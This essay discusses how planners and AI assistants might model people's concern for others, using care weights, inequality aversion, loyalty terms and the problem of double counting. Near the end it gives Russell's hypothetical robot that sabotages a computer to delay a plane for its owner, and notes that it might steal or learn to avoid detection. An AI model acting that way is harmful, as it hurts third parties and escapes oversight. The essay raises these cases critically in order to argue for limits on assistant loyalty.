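Suppose her employer offers her overtime on Thursday evening, when she usually visits her father. The overtime is worth 6 to her after allowing for tiredness, and missing a visit would be a loss of 10 to her father on the same scale. A planner that assumes self-interest counts only the 6 and predicts that she will work. Its schedule lists her as working, with no cover arranged, but she goes to her father's bedside instead.

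The planner valued the money correctly but left out her father's well-being. If Maya multiplies his well-being by a care weight a, working is worth 6 − 10a to her and visiting is worth 0, so she should visit whenever a is above 0.6. If a is 0.8, his loss counts as 8 in her decision, which is more than the 6 she gains from working.

### Formulas for caring about someone

The simplest formula adds the other person's well-being to one's own:

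U = own well-being + a × the other's well-being

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, take this version from the economists James Andreoni and John Miller, with a weight that runs from 0 to 1. That range may be wide enough for strangers, but it is too narrow for some families. A mother who would accept a loss of 10 to spare her child a loss of 5 has a weight of at least 2. Geary and colleagues prefer a version that shares out a fixed amount of concern:

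U = (1 − α) × own well-being + α × the other's well-being

Here α = 1 describes someone who ignores her own interests completely. The simpler formula can only approach this case as its weight grows. Maya's threshold of 0.6 becomes α = 0.375, because 0.375 divided by 0.625 is 0.6.

Psychologists often use an angle instead, which they call social value orientation. In the form that Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied to drivers, it reads

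U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × the other's payoff

At 0 degrees a person considers only her own payoff, at 45 degrees she weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90 degrees she considers only the other person's. At −45 degrees she would give something up to make the other person worse off. The care weight is the tangent of the angle, so Maya visits her father if her angle is above about 31 degrees. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies that classified about half of people as prosocial, near 45 degrees, and about two fifths as individualistic, near 0.

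All these formulas give the other person the same weight however well off he is. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 that does not. In their theory of inequality aversion, people dislike being worse off than someone else and also, usually less strongly, dislike being better off:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is one's own payoff and y the other person's, α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. (This α is unrelated to the one in Geary's formula.) The theory explains behaviour that a positive care weight cannot. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 pounds, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse an offer of 2 pounds. Someone with a positive care weight would never refuse it, because she would lose 2 pounds and the other player would lose 8. For Fehr and Schmidt's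 player, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses if α is above one third.

The formula is less convincing for families. As long as Maya is better off than her father, it gives the same answer as a care weight of β/(1 − β), and she visits him if β is above 0.375. But if he were better off, the weight would be negative, and an exhausted daughter would want her contented father to be less happy. Carers may sometimes resent a cheerful patient, but parents generally keep helping children who are happier than they are. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain how people divide money in experiments, mostly with strangers, and their formula has no term for who the other person is.

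The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and their colleagues suggest that the mind keeps a separate "welfare trade-off ratio" for each person one knows, which is mathematically a care weight. If Maya is indifferent between 30 pounds for herself and 50 pounds for her father, her ratio towards him is 0.6. Her ratio might be 0.3 towards her brother and 0.05 towards a colleague, so a planner that measured only her generosity with strangers would badly underestimate how much she will do for her family.

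Tooby and Cosmides also say that the ratio depends on kinship and on how valuable someone is as a partner, and that it can be higher when the other person is watching. They think that guilt raises a person's own ratio after they have treated someone too carelessly, and that anger is partly an attempt to raise someone else's. On this account, Maya might visit her father more for a while after forgetting his birthday. A planner with one fixed number for each relationship would miss that, but it could still do much better than one that assumed self-interest.

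### Inferring the weight from a visit

Nobody needs to ask Maya for her care weight, because a planner can estimate it from what she does. Suppose it thinks that her weight is either 0 or 0.8, with equal probability. It also allows for some randomness in her choices, using the Boltzmann formula, so that

chance of a visit = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × utility gain from visiting))

The gain is 10a − 6. If her weight is 0, the gain is −6 and she visits about 5 percent of the time. If it is 0.8, the gain is 2 and she visits about 73 percent of the time. When she does visit, the planner multiplies each prior probability by the chance of what it saw. The probability that her weight is 0.8 becomes

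0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.94

One visit is enough because a self-interested person would rarely have made it. The planner would have learned much less from a visit on an evening when Maya had no offer of overtime. If Maya had worked instead, the probability would have fallen from 50 percent to 22 percent.

The conclusion depends heavily on which explanations the planner considers. Suppose it adds the possibility that Maya cares nothing for her father but dislikes her manager so much that the overtime is worth −2 to her. Staying away from work then also gains her 2, so she again has a 73 percent chance of refusing the shift. If the planner starts with the three explanations equally likely, one visit leaves the care weight and the dislike at 48 percent each, and the two would remain equally likely after any number of similar Thursdays.

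A planner without a care weight could fit everything Maya has done so far by adjusting its estimate of her own interests. But its predictions differ from those of a planner with a care weight when her father's situation changes. If her brother is staying with him for the week and he would lose nothing from a missed visit, the planner with a care weight of 0.8 predicts a 5 percent chance that she will turn down the shift, while the one that explains her refusals by her manager still predicts 73 percent. If her father is in hospital and would lose 20 from a missed visit, they predict 99 and 73 percent. So when Maya accepts a shift during her brother's visit, the probability of the care-weight explanation rises from 48 to 74 percent.

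The planner has to estimate both how much she cares and how much her father loses, but it observes only the product of the two. A weight of 0.8 and a loss of 10 give the same prediction as a weight of 1.6 and a loss of 5. The planner can still predict her well if it knows that a night in hospital is about twice as bad for him as an ordinary missed visit. But the 0.8 has meaning only relative to the scale on which the planner measures his losses, which matters a great deal when comparing carers or adding up several people's utilities.

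### What the driving studies found

Traffic is a good test of these formulas because researchers have recordings of many thousands of drivers choosing whether to make room for someone. Schwarting and colleagues studied 92 merges on US Highway 101 in California. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what drivers generally want, such as progress and comfort. Their program treated each merge as a game in which every driver responds to the others. It calculated how each driver would move at different angles of social value orientation, compared these paths with what the driver had done so far, and used the best match to predict what would happen next.

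The baseline prediction method assumed that each driver treated the other cars as obstacles that would stay in their lanes. Modeling the merge as a game between purely self-interested drivers gave 94.7% of the baseline's squared error in predicting positions. Giving each driver the constant angle that best fitted that merge reduced this to 82.1%, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it to 75.3%.

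The error therefore fell by about 25 percent, the figure that Schwarting and colleagues emphasize, but some of this improvement came from treating the merge as a game. The updated angle, which adds one number per driver, reduced the error by about 20 percent compared with the self-interested version of the same game. This substantial reduction is the better measure of what a term for other people's payoffs contributes.

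It is much less clear that the number measures care. In one merge, both drivers had angles near 0 after two seconds, and the driver in the lane left no gap. At five seconds he dropped back and his estimated angle rose. Once the other car was in, he closed up again and his angle returned to a self-interested level. Lasting concern for someone does not come and go within a few seconds, and these two people had probably never met. He may have yielded from a brief impulse of courtesy or to avoid a dent, and the angle would have risen either way.

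Later studies have also found that such a term improves predictions. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, filmed an intersection in Shanghai during the evening rush hour and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and a car going straight. Their model predicted both cars' paths up to 1.2 seconds ahead. Adding an estimate of each driver's social preference to the model reduced the average error by 9.0 percent and the error at the end of the path by 14.5 percent.

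Zhao and colleagues weigh a driver's individual goals against the shared goal of avoiding a collision. They chose not to put the weight on the other driver's payoff because, they point out, avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it makes little sense to assign that benefit to one of them. Under their formula, a driver who cared only about his own safety could still get a cooperative score.

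A negative score was equally ambiguous. Many of the drivers who turned left ahead of an oncoming car were scored as competitive, which in the formula means that they preferred more conflict to less. But they tended to do this when they had more time to spare, and the gaps they left were not reliably smaller than those of cooperative drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they were signalling to the other driver that they would not yield. If so, a planner that treated their scores as evidence of malice would be misinterpreting a useful signal.

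*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) combined the angle with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible path. Given three seconds of driving, the program predicted the next five. On recordings from two American highways, its best predicted path was on average 0.28 metres from the real one, compared with 0.35 metres for the strongest of six earlier systems. The error rose to 0.41 metres without the social angle and the automated car's own planned route. Because both were removed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the angle contributed.

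In one example from the same study, a driver slowed down, merged and then sped up again, and her estimated angle rose towards 135 degrees as she sped up. Zhou and colleagues take this to reflect the benefit to both drivers. But the cosine of 135 degrees is negative, so according to the formula she was trying to make her own journey worse. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) excludes such angles as abnormal. The number can still be useful to a neural network, which learns what usually happens next when the number is high, even if the number doesn't correctly describe anyone's motives.

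The driving studies support adding a term for how people respond to each other's interests, even when they are strangers who interact for only a few seconds. They provide very little evidence about love or loyalty. They probably understate how much a care weight would help predict what Maya will do, since she has far more reason to make sacrifices for her father than for another motorist.

### When the other person cares too

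Maya's father may not want her to lose the overtime for his sake. A care weight on his well-being ignores this, because his concern for her is part of what he wants and not part of how his own life goes. Geary and colleagues offer a formula that takes it into account. They assume that each person cares about what the other wants, all things considered. Maya's utility then depends on her father's, which depends on hers, and solving the two equations together gives

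U₁ = [(1 − α₁) r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂) r₂] / (1 − α₁α₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are Maya's and her father's own payoffs, and α₁ and α₂ are the shares of concern that each gives to the other. Maya's effective care weight on her father's payoff is her ordinary weight multiplied by (1 − α₂). If her ordinary weight is 0.8 and he gives her 40 percent of his concern (α₂ = 0.4), her effective weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so she takes the overtime.

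The formula predicts that a more loving father gets fewer visits, which seems odd, but many parents do tell their children to go and earn the money. It fits a daughter who takes that advice, but not one who thinks her father is being too generous and visits him anyway. Maya's father has dementia, which also complicates the prediction. He may no longer be able to weigh her interests, so she has to decide whether to go by what he would have said five years ago.

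Geary and colleagues looked for this kind of mutual adjustment in an experiment with 11 people in a driving simulator. The participants had to change lanes near an automated car. Before each attempt, the experimenters told them that the car would be more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they had been. The car actually ran the same passive program every time. When participants thought the car was more aggressive than they were, they consistently merged behind it, and when they thought it was less aggressive, they merged ahead. A model that puts a fixed weight on the other driver's payoff does not predict this change.

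This shows that people's behaviour depends on what they believe about the other driver, but it doesn't show that they care about his concerns. A completely selfish driver would also wait for an aggressive car, to avoid being hit. The sample was very small, and each person made only four attempts under these conditions. Motives would be just as unclear in Maya's family. If she visits less after hearing that her father wants her to have the money, she may be respecting his wishes or simply expecting him to complain less.

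Two caring people can also get in each other's way. Geary and colleagues simulated pairs of cars negotiating a lane change. Pairs that agreed which car would go first finished in about five or six seconds on average, but pairs in which each car gave way to the other never finished within the ten seconds allowed. Maya and her brother could have the same problem if each kept insisting that the other take the weekend off. Calderone and Oishi proved that when two players weigh each other's costs, the equilibrium, where neither wants to change course, can shift a long way, and in some simple games without limit. Adding a care weight for each family member to a planner could therefore change its predictions a lot.

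### Predicting people without a care weight

The people who wrote all these models decided in advance to give care its own number. Centaur, a language model, instead learned directly from people's choices in psychological experiments. To build it, Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took an existing language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out in ordinary language. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments include risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas.

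Centaur has no term for care or guilt and no rule about fairness, but Binz and colleagues report that it predicts the choices of people it was not trained on better than existing psychological models do, and that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment described in words. So predicting people doesn't strictly require an explicit term for care. If people in the training experiments gave up money for others, the program can learn when they tended to, just as it can learn when they tended to gamble.

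But a program without the term can still make predictions that reflect care. Someone could describe Maya's Thursday to a model like Centaur many times, changing only the pay or what her father would lose. Suppose that raising his loss by 10 increased the log-odds of a visit by 4, and raising the pay by 10 reduced them by 5. The model would then be predicting as if her care weight were 4/5, or 0.8, although nobody had programmed that number in. If its predictions didn't change at all with her father's loss, it would make the same mistakes as the self-interested planner. Any program that predicts carers well has to be sensitive to what happens to the people they care for, but that doesn't settle whether it also contains something that resembles an emotion.

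An explicit weight still has some advantages. It can be learned from a single visit, as in the example above, while Centaur needed millions of choices by other people. Maya could also inspect the weight and correct it. If the assistant showed her that it gave her brother a weight of zero because she never visits him, she could explain that he lives in Canada. Centaur's training data also may not suit her case, because people in psychological experiments mostly make choices for themselves or about strangers, for small sums or points. A program trained on those choices could predict the average participant very well and still fail to predict what a daughter will do for her father.

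The two methods can work together. A large model could supply a first guess about how daughters in Maya's position usually behave, and the planner could then adjust her care weight as it observed more of her behavior. *SocialTraj* already does something similar with drivers. It estimates an angle for each one and passes it to a neural network.

### Why loyalty needs more than one weight

Suppose a neighbour whom Maya's father likes offers to sit with him on Thursday, so the harm to him from a missed visit falls to 2. With a care weight of 0.8, Maya's gain from visiting is 0.8 × 2 − 6 = −4.4, and the planner predicts only a 10 percent chance that she will go. But suppose she goes anyway, perhaps because she promised him she would come every Thursday. To explain this by care alone, the planner would have to raise her care weight above 3, and it would then predict that she would accept a loss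 three times as large as the discomfort she spared him.

Amartya Sen described this difficulty in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping him also helps her. She acts from commitment when she chooses something that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative, even after counting her feelings about it. Sen's example is two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed, though he admits that he would have taken the small one himself. If he had wanted the other boy to enjoy the large apple, he would have had no reason to complain. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small one out of good manners rather than sympathy.

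The care-weight formula does not distinguish sympathy from commitment. Her father's loss of 10 counts as 8 whether it makes Maya miserable or she simply thinks she ought to prevent it. But the two motives lead to different predictions. If she acted only from sympathy, she could also feel better by not hearing about him, so a job abroad with little contact might suit her. Not hearing about him would leave her reasons unchanged if she acted from commitment. Sen concluded that economists expected too much of one ranking of outcomes, which they used to describe a person's interests, welfare and choices all at once.

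In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explains why people might have feelings that hold them to a course of action. He imagines a man with a 200-dollar briefcase who would lose 300 dollars in earnings if he went to court to get it back. A thief who knows that the man is coldly rational can safely take the briefcase, but a thief who knows that theft makes him furious will leave it alone, and the man will never have to go to court. Frank thinks that love and guilt work in a similar way. It would be risky to marry someone who would leave as soon as a better partner was available. Love makes a person worth trusting because it stops them from looking for someone better, provided that others can recognize the feeling and it is hard to fake.

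For prediction, the important point is that these feelings don't follow the stakes of the particular evening. Maya's guilt about breaking a promise may be just as strong when the neighbour is there. A planner could represent it as a fixed amount k that she loses by letting her father down:

U = own well-being + a × his well-being − k × (1 if she lets him down, otherwise 0)

With a = 0.8 and k = 5, her gain from visiting when the neighbour is there becomes 1.6 + 5 − 6 = 0.6, and the chance that she goes rises from 10 to 57 percent. Frank's theory doesn't specify how large k is for Maya or what counts as letting someone down. The planner would have to learn both, and the second probably requires talking to her.

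The formula also leaves out what her father wants. The developmental psychologist Lindsey Powell has proposed that even infants understand affiliation as one person consistently taking on another's goals and needs. She argues that this could explain what infants expect of people who help or imitate each other, or who belong to the same group, without assuming that infants are born with a moral sense. Her proposal is about how people recognize affiliation in others, but it also suggests that a planner should treat repeated help with very different things as much stronger evidence that two people are close than a single favour.

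Adopting someone's goals differs slightly from caring about his well-being. Maya's father spent years restoring an old boat, but he no longer asks about it, and a new coat of varnish wouldn't benefit him. A care weight on his well-being therefore predicts that she will sell the boat, while a weight on his goals predicts that she may spend a weekend varnishing it. People also stay loyal in this way to the dead, whose lives can no longer go better or worse in any ordinary sense. So to predict loyalty, a planner would need a weight on each person's well-being, a separate weight on that person's goals, and a penalty for abandoning him that doesn't shrink when his need does.

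### An experiment to separate loyalty from care

More terms always make a model fit past behaviour better, so researchers would need a situation in which care and loyalty predict different things. Ordinary weeks don't provide one. One daughter might have a care weight of 0.8 and no loyalty term, and another a care weight of 0.3 and a loyalty term of 5. If the overtime is worth 6 and a missed visit harms the father by 10, both daughters gain 2 from visiting, and both visit 73 percent of the time.

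The two daughters behave differently if someone else can help the father equally well, so that he loses nothing when his daughter stays away. The daughter who cares only about his well-being now has a gain of −6 from going, and she goes 5 percent of the time. The loyal daughter has a gain of −1 and goes 38 percent of the time.

An experiment could use this difference by offering people who look after a parent a series of choices between a payment and an hour's work for the parent. Researchers would carry out one of the choices at random, so that every answer might count. The payment and the benefit to the parent would vary, and in half the choices a competent stranger would do the work if the participant declined. If participants acted only from care, then when the stranger was available, the parent's need for the work would not affect their choices, and they would take the money about as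 often as they would to avoid any dull job. If they were loyal, some would still insist on doing the work themselves.

The task would have to be boring and out of the parent's sight, such as sorting old insurance papers, because participants might otherwise choose it for the company. The parent should not find out who did it, since some participants might want gratitude. Some people also get a warm glow from being the one who helps, whoever benefits. To control for this, the same participants would face similar choices about a stranger's parent. If they insisted on doing the work for the stranger's parent too, the extra term would not represent loyalty, because loyalty is to a particular person.

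Another set of choices could leave the parent's interests unaffected. Suppose a neighbour once tried to stop Maya's father from building a wheelchair ramp. The ramp is finished and nothing can be done about it now, but the neighbour offers Maya 50 pounds to type up his old letters of complaint. Her father will never know. A care weight on her father's well-being, however large, gives Maya no reason to refuse. If people often refused such offers when the letters attacked their own parent, but accepted when the letters attacked someone else, care for the parent's well-being could not explain the difference.

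Researchers would then fit the models to half of the choices and see which better predicted the other half. They could also raise the payment to test whether loyalty works like a fixed amount. If k is 5 and a stranger can do the work, an offer worth 20 should persuade almost everyone. Some people might still refuse the most the researchers could afford to pay, and their loyalty would be closer to Sen's idea of commitment than to a sum weighed against pay. If a planner found this in Maya, it would do better to treat her Thursdays as unavailable and look for overtime on another evening.

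## How an assistant should count people's attachments, and whom it should be loyal to

An assistant can use Maya's care weight for her father to help predict which shifts she will refuse, but that weight doesn't determine how much her love should count when the assistant chooses a plan. This is harder to decide when the plan also affects people whom nobody loves.

### Counting her father twice

Suppose a charity uses an assistant to share out its volunteers' time, and one volunteer has a free afternoon. A visit would be worth 5 to Maya's father and 8 to an elderly neighbour who has no family or friends. Maya's care weight for her father is 0.8, and his for her is 0.5. If the assistant tries to give everyone as much as possible of what they want, it adds up three utilities:

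Maya's utility = her well-being + 0.8 × her father's well-being

Her father's utility = his well-being + 0.5 × Maya's well-being

The neighbour's utility = his own well-being

Maya's well-being has a weight of 1.5 in the total, her father's 1.8 and the neighbour's 1. Visiting her father counts as 1.8 × 5 = 9 and visiting the neighbour as 1 × 8 = 8. The neighbour needs the visit more, but nobody cares about him, so his well-being gets no extra weight and the volunteer goes to her father.

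The economist Yew-Kwang Ng objects to this kind of double counting in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). He argues that a sum that includes each person's well-being already gives the father full weight, so there is no reason to add Maya's concern for him. Ng compares the case to laws against child neglect, which should make a child's welfare count as much as the parents' welfare, but not more. By the same reasoning, the father wouldn't get extra weight just because two people want him to do well.

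The distortion grows if Maya and her father each care about the other's utility, not just the other's well-being. Helping him then gives her more of what she wants, which in turn gives him more of what he wants. Each round multiplies the effect by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … comes to about 1.67. The father's weight rises to 3, so the neighbour would have to gain more than 15 from the visit to get it. The sums stay finite only if the product of the two care weights is below 1. If a couple each gave the other's utility a weight of 1, the total would grow without limit, and the smallest favour to them would outweigh anything the neighbour needed. Russell mentions this circularity in a note to *Human Compatible*, where he attaches care to well-being instead.

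The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an agent acting for several people must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. He argued that an impersonal agent should use equal weights, but his theorem allows others, so it doesn't require the assistant to simply add up the utilities. If the charity's assistant multiplies Maya's utility by 5/6, her father's by 1/3 and the neighbour's by 1, each person's well-being counts exactly once, and the neighbour gets his visit.

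Counting well-being once can go wrong in a different way. Suppose a mother gives her small son's well-being a care weight of 2, and he doesn't yet care about hers. She wants to give up something worth 10 to her so that he can have something worth 6 to him. Counting her care for him, she gains 2 and he gains 6, but their total well-being falls by 4, so an assistant that maximized the total would try to stop her. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5 this can't happen, because any change that both Maya and her father want also raises their combined well-being. It seems best to count well-being once when dividing help between people with competing claims, and to leave people free to make sacrifices for each other.

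All these sums are meaningful only if the father's 5 and the neighbour's 8 are on the same scale. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought that nobody could know this, since one person's feelings might be a thousand times stronger than another's without any outward sign. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and suggests comparing how much time different people would give up for the same thing. This would not work well for the neighbour, who has plenty of time and would give up hours of it for a short visit.

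### What Maya loses if her love does not count

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a stricter conclusion from double counting. In 1977 he defined "external" preferences as preferences about what goods and opportunities other people get, and he argued that a government weighing its citizens' preferences should leave out the external ones. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If the town counts the preferences of people who never swim but admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as his own. Ng reports that by 1995 Harsanyi also wanted to exclude all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

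This may be a good rule for a town, but it would be a bad one for Maya's assistant. Suppose the job abroad would be worth 4 to her, after allowing for how much she would miss her father, and would leave him worse off by 6. Her utility would fall by 0.8, because 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8. But if her assistant served only her and ignored her external preferences, it would count a gain of 4 and tell her to go. Dworkin's rule works for a town because the swimmers vote too. Maya's assistant counts her father's welfare only through her love for him, so if it ignores that love, it ignores him completely.

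The four ways of counting compare as follows.

| What the assistant adds up | Visit to father (5) or neighbour (8) | Job abroad (Maya +4, father −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's well-being | 0 or 0: no preference | +4: go |
| Maya's utility | 4 or 0: father | −0.8: stay |
| Everyone's utility | 9 or 8: father | −4.8: stay |
| Everyone's well-being | 5 or 8: neighbour | −2: stay |

Only the last method sends the volunteer to the neighbour and keeps Maya at home. But that method would not always be right for her own assistant. If her leaving lowered her father's well-being by 4.5, total well-being would fall by 0.5, while her utility would rise by 0.4. An assistant that worked for Maya would tell her that, by her own standards, she should probably go, whereas an impartial one would give her father more weight than she does and tell her to stay.

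The assistant can count Maya's love for her father without accepting her estimate of what he would lose. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that a person's informed preferences are what matter, meaning the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug because he is mistaken about which one works. Maya may think that her father would lose 6 if she left when, with a good nurse, he would lose only 3. Her utility would then rise by 1.6. The assistant could give her evidence that he would lose less than she thinks, without asking her to love him any less.

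### Grief counts, but so does the truth

Ng disagrees with Dworkin and the later Harsanyi about "minding", where another person's welfare affects one's own happiness. He separates it from "concerning", where one simply wants the other person to do well, much as Sen separated sympathy from commitment. Ng thinks minding should count because it changes how Maya's own life goes. If the volunteer's visit to her father also spared Maya an afternoon of worry, and that relief were worth 2 to her, the visit would be worth 7 in total, less than the neighbour's 8. If the relief were worth 4, the total would be 9, and her father should get the visit.

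Economists have told Ng that people can't be concerned for others apart from the effect on their own happiness, because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives someone two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives her 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives her 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion each. She will forget this world as soon as she presses either, so she can't feel guilty later. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, although it would make them slightly less happy. The case is strange, but it separates concern for others from concern for one's own happiness. Harsanyi gives a more ordinary example of parents who make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, with their own pleasure in it being secondary.

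Ng also imagines drawing lots to decide which of two similar people must die. One has many loving relatives, and the other is single with no close friends. He thinks most people would hope the first survives, because more people would suffer if she died. This is hard to deny, but a hospital that gave beds to patients with larger families would treat lonely people as worth less. Ng accepts that practical difficulties and bad side effects may justify ignoring even some preferences that affect people's happiness. The charity's assistant has such a reason, because it may be the only visitor the neighbour can hope for.

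If an assistant counted only feelings, it would also have a reason to lie. Suppose Maya's father falls while she is away and recovers within an hour. She would be happier not knowing, and he has already forgotten. Harsanyi objects that people want the real thing, not a "fool's paradise". Maya wants her father to be safe, and a false report that he is safe doesn't give her that. This is a good reason for her assistant to consider what she wants, not just how she feels.

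### Spite and envy

People's preferences about others aren't always kind. Suppose Maya's father still hates the man who tried to stop his wheelchair ramp, and he and two other people on the street each give that man a care weight of −0.5. An assistant that summed everyone's utilities would give the man's well-being a weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would count a leak in the man's roof as a good thing.

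Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, and later proposed excluding all external preferences. He argued for the earlier rule, in a passage Russell quotes with approval, that goodwill towards one person can never oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Under that earlier rule, the man with the leaking roof gets his full weight of 1 back. Russell says designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" to exclude such antisocial preferences.

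Spite can be hard to recognize. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes it as a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so also hurts oneself, and distinguishes it from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. If Maya spends her only free weekend on a complaint against a nursing agency that neglected her father, she may look spiteful to a program that counts only what she and the agency lose. Russell notes that revenge helps keep people in line, but that punishment aimed at deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. The assistant could therefore help her get the agency to change its practices but refuse to help her ruin the young nurse who forgot a dose.

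Envy is harder to remove than hatred. Russell gives a simplified formula for someone who cares about another person with weight C, envies him with weight E and takes pride in being better off with weight P:

U = (1 + E + P) × own well-being + (C − E − P) × the other's well-being

Suppose Maya cares about her brother with a weight of 0.5 but also envies his freedom with a weight of 0.2. Her utility is then 1.2 times her own well-being plus 0.3 times his. She would make the same choices if she cared about him with a weight of 0.25 and felt no envy, because 0.3 is a quarter of 1.2. To ignore her envy, an assistant would have to know which description was true, since it would give her brother a weight of 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. It couldn't learn this from her choices, but she might be able to tell it.

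In slides from a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposes to "zero out" pride and envy along with sadism. He is less sure in his book, because pride and envy are very common and some forms of them may be essential to self-esteem. He retells the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Nobody should help that farmer hurt his neighbour, but an assistant might reasonably give some weight to Maya's wish not to be the only one in her family who has given up a career, even though that wish is partly envy.

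An AI system might also become spiteful itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite during training. This could make the system easier to exploit, but the Center doesn't think that risk outweighs the benefit.

### Why kind people can end up with less

Russell would ignore the negative care weights but keep the positive ones, and in his simple model the machine maximizes the sum of utilities. It would therefore still send the volunteer to Maya's father rather than the neighbour. It could also treat Maya unfairly compared with her brother. Suppose she gives his well-being a weight of 0.3 and he gives hers none. One free afternoon of nursing cover would be worth 10 to her or 8 to him. Her gain counts as 10 and his as 1.3 × 8 = 10.4, so he gets the afternoon.

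In Russell's model, the nicer person typically ends up with less well-being, which he admits may look grossly unfair. But he points out that she would be content, and would even resist being given more at the other's expense. For anyone who finds this unrealistic, he gives the example of a parent with a newborn daughter. If the nicer person did feel resentment, the formula would need another term for it.

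The example of the parent is persuasive, but the brother, unlike a baby, can change how much care he shows. If he came to care about Maya as much as she cares about him, her gain would count as 13 and she would get the afternoon. So he does better by caring less, or by hiding how much he cares, and an assistant that learned care weights from behaviour would reward him for never asking how she was. If the assistant counted each person's well-being once, he would have no reason to hide how much he cares.

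### Partial people and impartial machines

*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, asks why we let people behave selfishly if we would insist that machines be altruistic. The same question applies to love. If the charity's assistant should send its volunteer to the neighbour, perhaps Maya should visit the neighbour before her father.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known answer in his essay "Persons, Character and Morality". He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to reason that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams thought that a man who reasoned this way had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams also argued that deep attachments give people a reason to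 go on living at all, and that without them nobody would have much reason to follow an impartial morality either.

If Williams is right, Maya doesn't owe her assistant a justification for visiting her father first, and it shouldn't ask for one. But his argument doesn't give the assistant attachments of its own. It has no wife or father, and its life doesn't become pointless if it helps a stranger. Russell similarly says that people, unlike machines, have rights that may conflict with a duty to help others. He would expect a robot, but not a person, to sacrifice its existence to save a human life. An assistant may favour Maya's father because she does, but its partiality can have limits that hers need not have.

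### The robot that delays a plane and the robot that leaves

The simplest approach would be to put no limit on an assistant's loyalty to its user. Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She finds that she has promised to have dinner with her husband on their twentieth anniversary and to meet the secretary-general the same evening. Robbie solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane.

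If Harriet cares about other people, Russell says, Robbie would never do this, because she wouldn't want it. But if she doesn't, Robbie might steal for her too. Some people propose making her legally liable for whatever he does, like the owner of a dog that bites a child. Russell expects liability to teach Robbie to avoid detection. Even within the law, Robbie would jump queues for her and walk past a man having a heart attack so that her ice cream didn't melt. People do fewer such things partly because they understand the moral principles behind the law, and partly because they aren't clever enough to find all the loopholes.

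An impartial robot would have the opposite fault. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to how much she paid for him, and that society might have to compensate her if it wanted him to help others.

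Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, answer the case of the plane by arguing that true loyalty includes respecting the user's values and social etiquette. A loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would. They also propose settings for how much weight the assistant gives other people, with a required minimum and some hard ethical limits. They admit that an assistant that takes its values from its user won't restrain a user whose values are bad, so the minimum matters most for users like the indifferent Harriet.

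A simple version of this rule would give Maya's well-being a weight of 1 and everyone else's either her own care weight for them or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Suppose the minimum is one third. Her father keeps his 0.8, so her assistant still advises her to stay for his sake when leaving would lower his well-being by 6. If it had a free afternoon, it would give her father help worth 5 to him (0.8 × 5 = 4) before giving the neighbour help worth 8 (8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7). But if the neighbour had fallen and help was worth 30 to him, that would count as 10, and the assistant would help him first. The man who opposed the ramp would still get one third even if Maya hated him. With a minimum of 0, the assistant could become as ruthless as the Robbie who delays planes. If the minimum were 1, it would give a stranger's well-being as much weight as Maya's, and might leave her to help the stranger.

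The minimum has to replace a low care weight, not be added to a high one. If the assistant gave Maya's father his 0.8 and then another third in his own right, his weight would be about 1.13. The assistant would then put his interests above Maya's, even though it is supposed to be loyal to her.

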